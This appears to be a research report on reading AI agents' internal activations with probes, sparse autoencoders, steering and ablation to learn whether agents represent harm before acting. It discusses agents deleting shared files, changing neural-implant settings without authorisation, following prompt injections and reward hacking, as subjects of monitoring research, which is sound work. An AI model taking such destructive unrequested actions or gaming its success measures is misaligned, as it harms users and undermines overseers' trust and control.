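# Did the Agent Know? Probing a Model's Internal States for Knowledge of Harm When It Acts Harmfully

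## How an agent's internal states are read

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that the text it writes can run a command, edit a file or send a message. Agents sometimes do damage that nobody asked for. Anyone with the model's weights can then examine the numbers the model computed while generating its commands, and test whether those numbers contained information about the damage. The methods come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

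In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to free disk space on a nearly full server. The agent lists the largest folders, finds a 400-gigabyte one called /data/shared, looks inside, and deletes it. Six colleagues were using it. Real cases look much the same. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model) lists deleting files the user had not asked to delete among the destructive operations in the company's internal coding sessions.

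Suppose the folder listing that the agent read before the deletion named the six owners. The warning was then in its input, but we don't know how the model interpreted it. Asking the agent afterwards does not help much, because its answer comes from a new computation whose input already includes the damage. A model that works out whose folder it was only when asked can describe the harm as fluently as one that had worked it out before the deletion. Activations from the moment of the deletion avoid this problem because they were computed before the damage appeared in the input.

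### The agent loop and the decision position

An agent works in a loop. It reads all the text so far, may write some reasoning, and calls a tool, whose output is added to the text. *Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for this loop. The context c₀ holds the instructions. At step t the model produces an action aₜ from the context cₜ₋₁, the environment returns an observation oₜ, and the new context is cₜ = (cₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ). In the disk case, a₁ lists folder sizes, a₂ lists the contents of /data/shared, and a₃ deletes it. The owners' names arrive in o₂, so they are in c₂ when the model produces the deletion, but not in c₁. A reading of the model's internal states therefore has to belong to a particular step rather than to the task as a whole.

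The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at each token: the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network, which transforms the information at that token. In the notation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use for this,

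h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where ℓ numbers the layers and MLP stands for the feed-forward network. The vector h at one layer and one token is an activation. A single run of the model over a long context therefore yields an enormous number of them, and a researcher has to choose which to read.

An agent's internal states are usually read at the decision position, the last token before the model begins to write its action. In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the state at this position can combine everything the agent has read before any part of the action exists. The top layer at this position produces the first token of the action. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) intervenes here, and *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) calls the last token of the prompt the "prediction position". Reading here also takes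 little extra compute, since the model must process its prompt before it can write anything, and *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) takes its activations from that ordinary pass.

The choice of token position changes what a reading means. A reading taken halfway through the deletion command is poor evidence of foresight, because the command is by then part of the input. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) averages the activations of the last 32 tokens before the action, which reduces noise but mixes the state at the decision with the states just before it. If a model reasons in writing and its reasoning contains the sentence "other people use this folder", a reading at the decision position may reflect little more than that sentence. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) avoids this by reading before the first token of reasoning, but that position may be hundreds of tokens before the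 command.

It also matters which model's activations are read. The system in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reads the internal states of a separate monitoring model, not those of the agent it monitors. This can work well for flagging harm, but the readings are not evidence of what the agent represented.

### The linear probe

The workhorse of the field is the linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. Building one takes five steps.

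1. Researchers collect many agent steps and label each one 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless).
2. They run the model over the context before each step and store the activation h at a chosen layer and position. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.
3. They fit a weight vector w, with one weight for each number in h, and a single number b. The probe's score is sigmoid(w·h + b), where w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
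4. Fitting means adjusting w and b until the scores of the labelled steps are as close to their labels as possible. The standard measure of the misfit is cross-entropy, which punishes confident errors heavily.
5. They score cases that played no part in the fitting.

What a probe detects depends on the labels used to train it. Luo and colleagues start from keyword matching, have large language models draft labels, and then have people review them. In their malicious tasks, a step that carries out the attack gets a 1, and a step where the agent shows caution or refuses gets a 0. A probe fitted to those labels learns to pick out steps at which the agent is about to do harm. That is useful, but a probe for recognition of harm would need different labels. An agent about to refuse may recognise the harm perfectly well, and these labels put it in the same class as an agent doing harmless work.

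How the researchers divide the cases into training and test sets matters almost as much. Steps from one task share file names, wording and history, so a probe trained on step 3 of a task can do well on step 4 just by recognizing the task. Luo and colleagues therefore keep all the steps of a task in the same set. They also add harmless steps that mimic the form of malicious commands, so that a probe cannot succeed just by detecting the syntax of a deletion.

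A toy example with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. It uses two matched pairs of training steps. The steps in each pair have the same command and differ only in whether other people use the folder. The harmful steps have activations (2, 0) and (3, 1), and their harmless counterparts have (0, 1) and (1, 2). Suppose fitting stops at w = (2, −2) and b = −1. For the harmful step (2, 0), w·h + b is 2×2 − 2×0 − 1 = 3, so the probe's score is sigmoid(3), or about 0.95. For its counterpart (0, 1), the sum is −3 and the score is about 0.05. The other pair gets the same scores, so the probe separates its training data perfectly. That is weak evidence that it works on new steps, so six held-out steps are a fairer test.

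| Held-out step | Label | Activation h | w·h + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the shared project folder | harmful | (2.5, 0.5) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Overwrite a colleague's backup | harmful | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Drop a table that another service reads | harmful | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Clear an expired cache in a shared folder | harmless | (1.5, 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Delete the agent's own temporary files | harmless | (0, 0.5) | −2 | 0.12 |
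| List folder sizes | harmless | (0.5, 2) | −4 | 0.02 |

With the cut-off at 0.5, the probe gets four of the six cases right. It misses the database table and wrongly flags the cache. With the cut-off at 0.2, it gets five right, though the probe and the model are unchanged. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. The probe correctly orders eight of the 3 × 3 = 9 such pairs here (the cache outscores the table), so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Chen and colleagues prefer AUROC because changing how they present a scenario to the model can shift all the scores together without changing their order. For the same reason, a probe with a good AUROC can still have a badly placed alarm threshold.

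A high value is evidence that the activation contains the information, but the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that researchers train the model and the probe separately, and that the model's own task plays no part once they have the activations. A low value is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

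### Directions, features and descriptions

A contrast vector is a simpler way to get a direction, and it needs no fitting. Researchers write matched prompts that differ in one respect, average the activations on each side, and subtract one average from the other. In the toy data the harmful mean is (2.5, 0.5) and the harmless mean is (0.5, 1.5), so the contrast vector is (2, −1). The probe's direction was (2, −2), which separates the same four points, so different methods can find different "harm directions". A contrast vector can show that the two groups of prompts differ along some line, and a new activation's strength along that line can serve as a score, but the vector doesn't identify which difference between the prompts produced it. If the harmful prompts also happen to be longer or more anxious in tone, the vector will reflect those differences too.

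Probes and contrast vectors find only the concepts researchers chose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Its training penalises both rebuilding errors and the use of many features at once. Researchers label each feature, for example as "security bypass", by reading the texts on which it is most active. Features can reveal concepts that researchers had not anticipated, and researchers can follow them token by token through a session. But the labels are interpretations and the dictionary has gaps, so the absence of an active harm feature is weak evidence that the model did not represent the harm. An active feature can also be misleading, and Anthropic had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature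 was active only because the model was reading about the concept.

Activation verbalizers describe a model's activations in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) take activations from the model under study, insert them at placeholder tokens in a second model's prompt, and ask the second model a question about them in plain English. They train the second model on questions with known answers, such as what instructions the studied model had received. One could ask such a verbalizer whether the folder belongs to someone else.

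*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains a verbalizer without known answers. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate, which does not require every sentence in them to be true.

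Verbalizers can invent details, and Anthropic gives more weight to a concept that recurs across several tokens than to any single description. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a less obvious problem, which is that a verbalizer may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. In the disk case, it could recover the list of owners, infer that the deletion would hurt them, and report a conclusion that the agent never drew.

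### Steering and ablation

The methods described so far read the agent's internal states without changing them, so the agent would have deleted the folder whether or not anyone stored its activations. An intervention changes activations during the run and lets the model continue, so researchers can compare its behavior with what it would have done otherwise.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α subtracts the direction. The direction may be a contrast vector, a probe's weights or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Adding half of the contrast vector to the missed case in the table moves it from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) and raises the probe's score from 0.27 to 0.88. That increase follows from the probe's arithmetic, so the informative test is whether the agent now writes a different command. If it reliably does,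 the direction affects behaviour, but Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector can disturb several things at once and work through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

Ablation takes a direction out. For a probe direction w the formula is

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖² is w·w. It removes the part of h that lies along w and keeps the rest. In the toy data the harmful activations (2, 0) and (3, 1) become (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the harmless ones become (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5). The old probe now gives all four the same score, 0.27. A new probe could still order three of the four harmful–harmless pairs correctly, so even here some of the information has survived the removal. An agent that acts just as before after an ablation may never have used the information, or it may have used another copy of it. If the behaviour does change, the removed direction mattered to it,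 provided that the ablation did not damage something else on the way.

Researchers can also copy an activation from one run into another. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* does this with pairs of prompts that differ in the verb of the request. It replaces the activation at one layer and position with its counterpart from the other prompt, holds the other positions at that layer fixed, and records whether the model now calls a tool. Because the model itself produced the replacement activation, the researcher does not have to choose a direction and a strength.

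Pushing a model's activations in any direction may change what it writes. Chen and colleagues therefore compare one of their interventions with a random push of the same size. The effect of a push along a harm direction counts as evidence about harm only if it is larger than the random push's effect.

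## What "knew but did not use" can mean

Language models that correctly call an action dangerous when asked about it often take the same kind of action when working as agents. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with three tests built from the same cases. The results are good evidence that agents have knowledge they do not act on, but they do not show what happens to that knowledge when the agent acts.

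### The gap between answers and actions

The cases come from ToolEmu, a simulated environment in which a language model generates the output of every tool, so an agent can delete files or send emails without affecting anything real. Several agents worked through its 144 scenarios and produced 934 trajectories, each a record of the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' responses. A language model evaluator found risky actions in 524 of them. Tang and colleagues removed near-duplicates and filtered the rest by hand, which left 328 trajectories. Each one supplied an item for all three tests.

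In the knowledge test, the model reads an abstract summary of the situation and the action, and answers whether the action is risky. One summary describes a user with a nearly full disk and an agent that deleted files without checking whether they were important. In the identification test, the model answers the same question about the trajectory itself, with all its commands and tool outputs. In the execution test, the trajectory stops before the risky action and the model carries on as the agent. An evaluator model scores the continuation for safety from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

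| Test | Lowest pass rate | Mean of nine models | Highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Identification | 60.4% | 78.2% | 88.4% |
| Execution | 4.9% | 13.3% | 25.6% |

(Tang and colleagues' abstract gives the drop from knowledge to identification as more than 23%, but their figures for the individual models work out at 21 percentage points.)

Because the tests share their cases, we can also infer something about single cases from the averages. A model that labels 78 of 100 trajectories as risky and continues only 13 of the 100 safely must act riskily in at least 65 of the cases it labels as risky. So the gap can't come from the models recognising risk in some cases and acting badly in others.

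Across the nine models, which date from 2023 to 2025, the gap between identification and execution had almost no correlation with general capability (−0.06, measured against scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models). More recently, *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) stopped trajectories at the point where a risky choice comes up and had 20 models write their reasoning and their next action. Judges graded the reasoning and the action separately. Models that recognised the risk in their reasoning tended to act more safely, but recognition did not guarantee a safe action.

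Some of the gap that Tang and colleagues measured comes from the tests. The knowledge test contains only risky actions, so a model that answers "yes" to everything gets full marks. Its summaries also point out much of what the model should notice itself. When a summary says that the agent deleted files "without verifying their importance", the model only has to agree that this was careless. The identification test is also easier than acting safely, because it shows the model the action and what followed, whereas an agent has to foresee the harm. The execution cases are ones where some agent had already gone wrong, so a 13% pass rate on them doesn't mean that agents act riskily 87% of the time in ordinary use.

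The criterion for passing is also debatable in some cases. In one execution case, a user asks the agent to delete every task with "Test" in its title from a to-do list. Claude 3 Opus finds two, "Test for Math Exam" and "Test Project Presentation", both in progress, and deletes them. The evaluation counts this as a failure because the agent did not check with the user first, but one could reasonably say that it did what the user asked.

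Even if the gap survived better tests that removed all these problems, it would still have several possible explanations. Tang and colleagues found that adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's execution pass rate from 18.3% to 55.2%, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, from 15.6% to 69.2%. They describe such guidelines as a way to make agents recall what they know about risk. That may be right, but guidelines could also raise the pass rate by making an agent give more weight to a risk it had already noticed, or by making clear that asking for confirmation is allowed.

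In a second intervention, Tang and colleagues had another copy of the agent's model criticise each proposed action, working from an abstract description of the situation, and then let the agent try again. Pass rates rose to between 45% and 80%. But the request for criticism may have prompted the model to use what it knew, which is also the problem with questioning an agent after the damage. Tang and colleagues write that the causes of the gap remain unclear. They suspect that developers do most safety training in conversations, and that this training transfers poorly to agents.

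### Stored and active belief

Philosophers distinguish knowledge that a person is currently using from knowledge that the person has but isn't using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He believes this occurrently on the rare occasions when the thought crosses his mind. The rest of the time he believes it only dispositionally, meaning he would think it if something prompted him. On one common picture of memory, a dispositional belief is stored and becomes occurrent when the mind retrieves it for reasoning or planning.

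In these terms, an agent might have a dispositional belief that deleting a shared folder destroys other people's work, but no occurrent belief that this deletion will do so. "Storage" is a slightly misleading word here, though. Most people believe that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, and so on, but nobody has stored each of these facts separately. They follow quickly from the fact that there are eight. Similarly, the agent in the disk case has to combine its general knowledge about deletion with a listing that contains six names. Failing to retrieve the harm therefore includes failing to draw an easy inference.

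Even an occurrent belief doesn't settle what someone will do. A person who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and think the umbrella will help. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise describes belief as guiding action together with desire, in that a person tends to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true. An agent could have the occurrent belief that the deletion will hurt six colleagues and still delete the folder because a different desire is stronger. It would then behave the same way as an agent that had never thought of the colleagues.

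Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, gives a reason to doubt that a correct answer proves stored belief. His example is a person who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. On his account, the person makes an occurrent judgment that the races are equal, but their dispositional state is somewhere between believing it and not believing it. A model that answers "yes, that is risky" and then reliably does the risky thing may be in a similar in-between state, where its answer is an occurrent judgment prompted by the question. Whether to call this knowledge is partly a matter of definition. This report needs only a modest definition, under which a model knows of a harm if it can identify the harm when asked directly, with the same information in its input.

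### Five states behind the same deletion

Five agents each read a listing that names the six owners of /data/shared, and each deletes the folder. Their internal states at the decision position differ.

The ignorant agent does not know that the deletion will destroy other people's work. Even when asked directly, with the listing still in its input, it gives the wrong answer. Perhaps it assumes the six names are old accounts that nobody uses.

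The unretrieved agent would pass that test, because if asked who would lose files, it would name the six colleagues and explain why. But at the decision position, its activations do not represent this deletion as harmful to them, at least not where the computation that selects the action could use it. A probe might still recover the six names, but the agent has not worked out that the command it is about to write would delete these colleagues' files.

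The disconnected agent has taken that step. A state at the decision position represents the deletion as destroying the colleagues' work. This state is available to the computation that selects the action but has little or no effect on the choice. It may still affect other things, such as whether the agent's closing message mentions the six owners. Whether real agents are like this is an empirical question, which later sections address.

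In the outweighed agent, the representation of harm does make the deletion less likely, but a stronger push towards freeing disk space overcomes it. People usually mean this when they say that an agent knew better and did it anyway.

The agent that judged the deletion acceptable also represents the loss, but treats the action as permitted, justified or not real. It may have concluded that the user is an administrator with the right to clear the folder, or that the server is a test server containing made-up names. Even if this conclusion is badly wrong, the agent isn't overriding an objection, because it sees no remaining objection. Researchers have some evidence of this state in real models, which later sections cover.

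It is often unclear from the agent's written reasoning which of these states it was in. Shang and colleagues grade reasoning on four levels, from no recognition of the risk to an explicit prediction of its consequences. At the second level, the agent mentions the risky element but treats it as just a fact about the environment. An agent that writes "the folder has six owners" and then deletes the folder would be at this level. It might not have inferred that the deletion could harm the owners, it might have inferred this but made the same choice anyway, or it might have assumed that the owners had agreed.

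*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a more direct solution, a "thought logging" system that would list an AI system's beliefs, desires and similar attitudes over time. The log could be limited to occurrent attitudes, such as active judgments. If it worked, it would show whether the agent had judged the deletion harmful before acting, which would distinguish the unretrieved agent from the disconnected one. But a list of judgments alone would not show which ones influenced the command, so the disconnected and outweighed agents could have identical entries for the harm. The paper also proposes logging reasons and mechanisms, and describes the whole programme as highly nontrivial.

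### When an activation represents a harm

Four of the five definitions depend on whether an internal state "represents" the harm, and researchers use that word in different ways. In machine learning, almost any activation counts as a representation. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of the concept across several fields, therefore uses "internal state" as a neutral term for anything that may or may not be a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science generally have stricter requirements, which Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns into three criteria that researchers can test on a language model.

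The criterion of information requires that the activations carry information about the property, for instance whether a folder is shared. The standard measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left once the activations are known. If half of the folders in a test are shared and half are private, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe that correctly classifies 80% of each kind leaves about 0.72 bits, so the activations must carry at least 0.28 bits of information about whether a folder is shared. But as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment without having any state that plays the role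 of representing it.

Harding's criterion of use fills that gap by requiring that the model use the information to perform its task. The test is to ablate the information, leaving everything else as intact as possible, and check whether performance drops in the way that losing that information should cause. In one of Harding's examples, a model chooses the verb after "the man with the children". If removing information about singular and plural shifts the model from "is" to an even split between "is" and "are", it was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has disturbed something else. Likewise, if an agent uses information about shared ownership, removing it should make the agent less careful with shared folders in particular. If the agent starts writing malformed commands instead, that is little evidence about whether it used the ownership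 information.

The remaining criterion is that the state could misrepresent the property, as a map can be wrong about a street. Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all. In the disk case, an agent might represent the folder as the user's own, and correcting that state would then make the agent more careful. The agent could still name the six owners when asked. By the definitions above, its knowledge is unretrieved, but it has a false belief about who owns the folder rather than no belief.

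Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers criteria that help separate retrieving information from using it. Besides whether a state carries information, Yetman asks whether the system could exploit that information, whether exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and whether the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, and a person can exploit it if they can navigate by the map. If they can use the map only to soak up spilled milk, they cannot exploit that information. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but this plays no part in navigation.

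These conditions match the steps from encoded to used fairly well. Encoded harm information meets the condition of information. Retrieved information is also exploitable by the computation that selects the action, and used information has a causal role in that selection. The disconnected agent falls between retrieval and use, which makes it difficult for both philosophers' accounts. Harding defines representation relative to a task, so the agent's state might represent the harm for answering questions but not for choosing commands. Yetman's practical test of exploitability is to change the state and see whether behaviour changes accordingly, but the disconnected agent's command stays the same. To show that the information was still available, researchers would need to find another setting in which the same state does change a command.

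None of these criteria measures the strength of a state's influence. An agent that represents the harm but gives more weight to other considerations meets all of them, and so does an agent that represents the harm and decides to leave the folder alone. To conclude that the harm was outweighed, we also need to know what considerations it was weighed against.

### A toy model of three agents

A very simple model shows which experiments could separate the states. The agent deletes the folder when m is positive, where

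m = T − w·h

T is the pull of the task, h is the strength of the active harm representation, and w is its weight in the choice. All three are single numbers, unlike the vectors w and h in the arithmetic of probes. Three agents each have m = 1, so they all delete the folder and an observer sees no difference between them.

| Agent | T | w | h | m as it stands | m with h set to 0 | m with 1 added to h | m with T lowered by 1.5 |
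|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Unretrieved | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Disconnected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

Setting h to 0 corresponds to ablating the harm representation. This changes only the outweighed agent, because only that agent had an active harm representation that counted against the deletion. Adding 1 to h corresponds to steering towards harm. This stops the outweighed and unretrieved agents but does not change the disconnected one, because it gives harm a weight of 0. Researchers who do both experiments can tell all three agents apart.

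All three agents still delete the folder after the ablation, so a researcher who records only whether the deletion happened would see no effect. If each agent deletes the folder with probability sigmoid(m), using the same function as the probe's score, then ablation raises the outweighed agent's deletion rate from 73% to 95% and leaves the other two at 73%. Detecting this change requires repeated runs or a direct reading of the model's output probabilities. Harding similarly notes that when a model already fails at a task, it is hard to say how much worse an ablation should make it. Cases in which the agent narrowly refrains from deleting would be more revealing.

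Lowering T makes the task less urgent, for example by leaving more room on the disk. In the toy model, all three agents then stop, although only one of them had been acting because the task outweighed the harm. Stopping at a lower T therefore doesn't show that an agent had weighed the harm before. The unretrieved agent stopped only because it had less reason to act, and it still hadn't thought of the colleagues.

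The same caution applies to one of the clearest findings of Shang and colleagues. They wrote pairs of scenarios with the same underlying goal, where the agent could carry out the request without causing the harm in one version but not in the other. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases when a safe way to carry out the request existed, and in 26.8% to 40.0% when it did not. This might be because the models give up safety when they can't otherwise complete the task. But a model that had overlooked the risk altogether would also act unsafely less often when a safe option was available, since it might choose that option without thinking about safety.

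These three experiments are not enough to identify ignorance or acceptance. An ignorant agent can have the same results as one that knows about the harm but doesn't retrieve that knowledge. Both can have no active harm representation and a weight of 2, and adding harm to their activations would stop both. Asking directly about the harm distinguishes them, because the ignorant agent answers wrong. The question-and-answer tests therefore remain useful, even though they cannot explain the gap by themselves.

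An agent that judges the deletion acceptable can respond to the three interventions like either the disconnected agent or the outweighed one, depending on how the judgment works. If permission switches off the effect of the harm, w is 2 but the product w·h no longer enters the sum. With T = 1 and h = 1, the agent then responds exactly like the disconnected one. If permission instead leaves the harm's effect in place and adds 2 to the pull of the task, the agent responds like the outweighed one. To recognise acceptance, researchers also have to find the representation of permission and intervene on it.

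### What the toy model leaves out

Real models are not linear, so a harm representation may have no effect until it is strong enough, which can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose that only the part of h above 1 affects m, so that m = T − w·max(0, h − 1). An agent with T = 1, w = 2 and h = 1 represents the harm at full strength by the standards of the earlier table. Ablating h leaves m at 1, and adding 1 to h lowers m to −1. The unretrieved agent shows the same pattern, but this agent had retrieved the harm. To notice the mistake, a researcher would need a separate, valid measurement of h.

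There is also no single harm concept. The agent might represent that the files belong to other people, that the deletion is permanent, and that the user would be upset. A model may also hold the same information in more than one place. Suppose two copies of a harm representation each have strength 1, and the choice depends only on the stronger. Ablating one copy then changes nothing, because the other still has strength 1, but adding 1 to either copy still stops the agent. An agent whose harm representation was outweighed therefore gives the same results as one whose harm representation was not retrieved. To address this, Harding requires an ablation to defeat every plausible probe for the property. Since nobody can train them all, Harding trains several as an approximation.

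The toy model also chooses in one step, whereas many agents write out their reasoning before they act. What an agent writes could strengthen the harm representation ("other people use this folder") or the pull of the task ("the server will crash within minutes"). Steering the model at the first token of its reasoning may then change the command only by changing the sentences in between. An agent's state can also change as it reasons. It can start with the harm unretrieved, work it out halfway through, and regard the deletion as acceptable by the time it writes the command.

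## Harm information that probes recover from acting agents

The toy model assumed that researchers can measure h, the strength of an agent's harm representation. They usually measure this with probes, and some studies from 2026 report accuracies above 90%. But high accuracy can support weaker or stronger claims. The weakest is that a trajectory is unsafe, meaning that some model's activations separate harmful runs from harmless ones once the whole record is available. A stronger claim is that the next action is risky, which requires a probe reading from before the action. The strongest is that the acting model itself represents its own next action as risky.

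A probe can predict harmful steps even if the model doesn't represent them as harmful, because someone other than the model usually decides which steps are harmful. Suppose labellers mark 50 steps as harmful and 50 as harmless, and 45 of the harmful steps but only 5 of the harmless ones are recursive deletions. A probe that detects only upcoming recursive deletions then has an AUROC of 0.90. For the probe to work, the model only has to represent the command it is about to write, since the judgment that the step is harmful came from the labellers.

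Four studies of agents show how much depends on these choices. Three were discussed earlier for their methods. The fourth, *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026), examines reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task.

| Study | Model read | Text it was reading | Position | Source of the labels | Compared with | Main score |
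|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Safety From Within* | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | Complete trajectories, mostly by other agents | Last token, plus the average over all tokens | Six benchmarks | Guard models, a fine-tuned model | Macro-F1 81–82 |
| *Beyond the Black Box* | GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 27B | Recorded trajectories from a dataset | Average of the last 32 tokens before the action | Keywords in tool names | No text baseline | Accuracy 89–90% |
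| Luo and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Its own run | Last token before the action | Keywords, AI annotators, human review | AI judges, guard models | Accuracy 95–99% |
| Wilhelm and Kao | Fine-tuned Qwen | Its own run | Reasoning tokens one step earlier | The environment's record of the action | Entropy, context features | AUROC 0.57 and 0.77 |

### Predicting that a trajectory is unsafe

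*Agent Safety From Within* applies its probe after a trajectory has ended, when any harmful action and its results are already in the text. The benchmarks label 42% of the paper's 9,487 trajectories unsafe. Results are reported as macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, weighted equally. A class's F1 score combines the share of its cases that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's labels for that class that are correct. A coin flip scores about 50 when the classes are balanced. On Qwen3-4B, the probe averages 80.7. The best guard model (a separate model that labels content as safe or unsafe) averages 62.3, or 65.5 with its threshold tuned to each benchmark.

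Most of this seemingly large advantage for reading activations comes from training on the benchmarks' labels. Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on the same trajectories to write "safe" or "unsafe" scored 84.2, higher than the probe. More elaborate readouts that combine activations from several layers reached 86.2. So the activations contain the information, but a model trained on the same labels can express nearly all of it in its output.

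The labels also mean different things in different benchmarks. When the probe was trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth, its average score fell to 62.6, close to the best guard's 61.1. On TraceSafe, a benchmark of tool-calling errors and attacks, its score dropped from 77.5 to 41.7, which is worse than chance. Much of what the probe had learned was therefore specific to its training benchmarks.

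The probe reads a separate model, so even a perfect score would provide little evidence about the agents that did the damage. In one of the benchmarks, OpenAgentSafety, these were five other agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini.

The AgentDojo benchmark comes closer to probing a model as it acts, because Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B were the agents in its runs. Some runs contained a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in the data a tool returns. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the planted task, so no judge had to decide what was unsafe. The Qwen3-4B probe scored 65.1 on these runs, its lowest result on the six benchmarks. However, the probe still read each run only after it had finished, and the score covers Qwen's and Llama's runs together.

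The paper applies the same probe to unfinished trajectories in two case studies. In one, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without authorisation. The probe's score is 0.81 at the patient's request, before the agent has done anything, and 0.90 when the agent changes the settings. The same kind of evidence appears in trajectories that end in a refusal. Before the agent acts, the probe is responding to the situation rather than to a coming action. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* documents this problem in three model families.

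### Predicting that the next action is risky

*Beyond the Black Box* probes the model before it acts. Its Tool-Risk probe uses features from sparse autoencoders to classify the next tool call as low, medium or high risk. On GPT-OSS 20B, the probe is 90.3% accurate, but always answering "low" would be 88.8% accurate because 876 of the 987 test steps are low-risk. Macro-F1 is more informative. The paper reports it as both 0.64 and 0.70, and its counts of correct and incorrect predictions give 0.70, compared with 0.31 for always answering "low". The probe found 49 of the 69 high-risk steps. A probe on the raw activations did better, with a macro-F1 of 0.80.

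It is less clear what the probe detects, because the risk label depends only on the name of the tool. Sending an email or running a shell command counts as high-risk whatever the email or command contains. In the disk case, an agent that used the shell for everything would get the same label for listing folder sizes as for deleting /data/shared. To predict these labels, a probe has to predict which tool the agent will use, and the topic of the conversation often reveals that. On Gemma, the features that contribute most respond to passwords, usernames and logging in, and the high-risk list includes tools for changing passwords and registering users. The paper interprets these features as cues about consequences, but the subject matter alone would explain them equally well. The paper doesn't include a classifier trained on the words of the request, which would help decide between these explanations.

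The probe also transferred poorly to BFCL, a separate function-calling benchmark, where it matched the expected risk tier on 46.6% of steps for GPT-OSS and 43.7% for Gemma. In one trading episode, it rated all five steps high-risk, including two that only looked up order details and account information.

The Tool-Risk score also may not reflect an agent's intentions, because the next action comes from the dataset and the model might have chosen differently. When GPT-OSS chose its own actions on held-out tasks, it called no tool at 34.2% of the steps that needed one. At steps like these, the label describes the risk of an action the model was not going to take.

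Luo and colleagues avoid this problem. Each model acts in a sandboxed Linux environment and reads its own history, and the label describes the command it then writes. On 469 held-out steps, the LLaMA probe is 99.2% accurate. The best AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reaches 96.2%, even though it can read the command and the probe cannot. The Gemma probe is 95.3% accurate on a much smaller test set, where it caught 13 of 14 harmful steps and wrongly flagged three of 72 harmless ones.

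However, the labels can largely be predicted from the user's request. Harmful steps come only from malicious tasks, where the user's instruction usually contains the harmful intent. Luo and colleagues kept only harmful and cautious steps from these tasks, so a rule that flagged every kept step from a malicious task as harmful would misclassify only the cautious ones. LLaMA's test runs contain 16 strong refusals. If those were the only cautious steps, this rule would be 96.6% accurate without using the agent's behaviour.

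The rule would do badly on Gemma, because Gemma's test runs contain 27 strong refusals. The probe raised only three false alarms in total, so it must have given a low score to at least 24 of those refusals. This makes it a poor measure of whether the model recognised the harm. It must also be picking up something else, most likely whether the model is about to comply.

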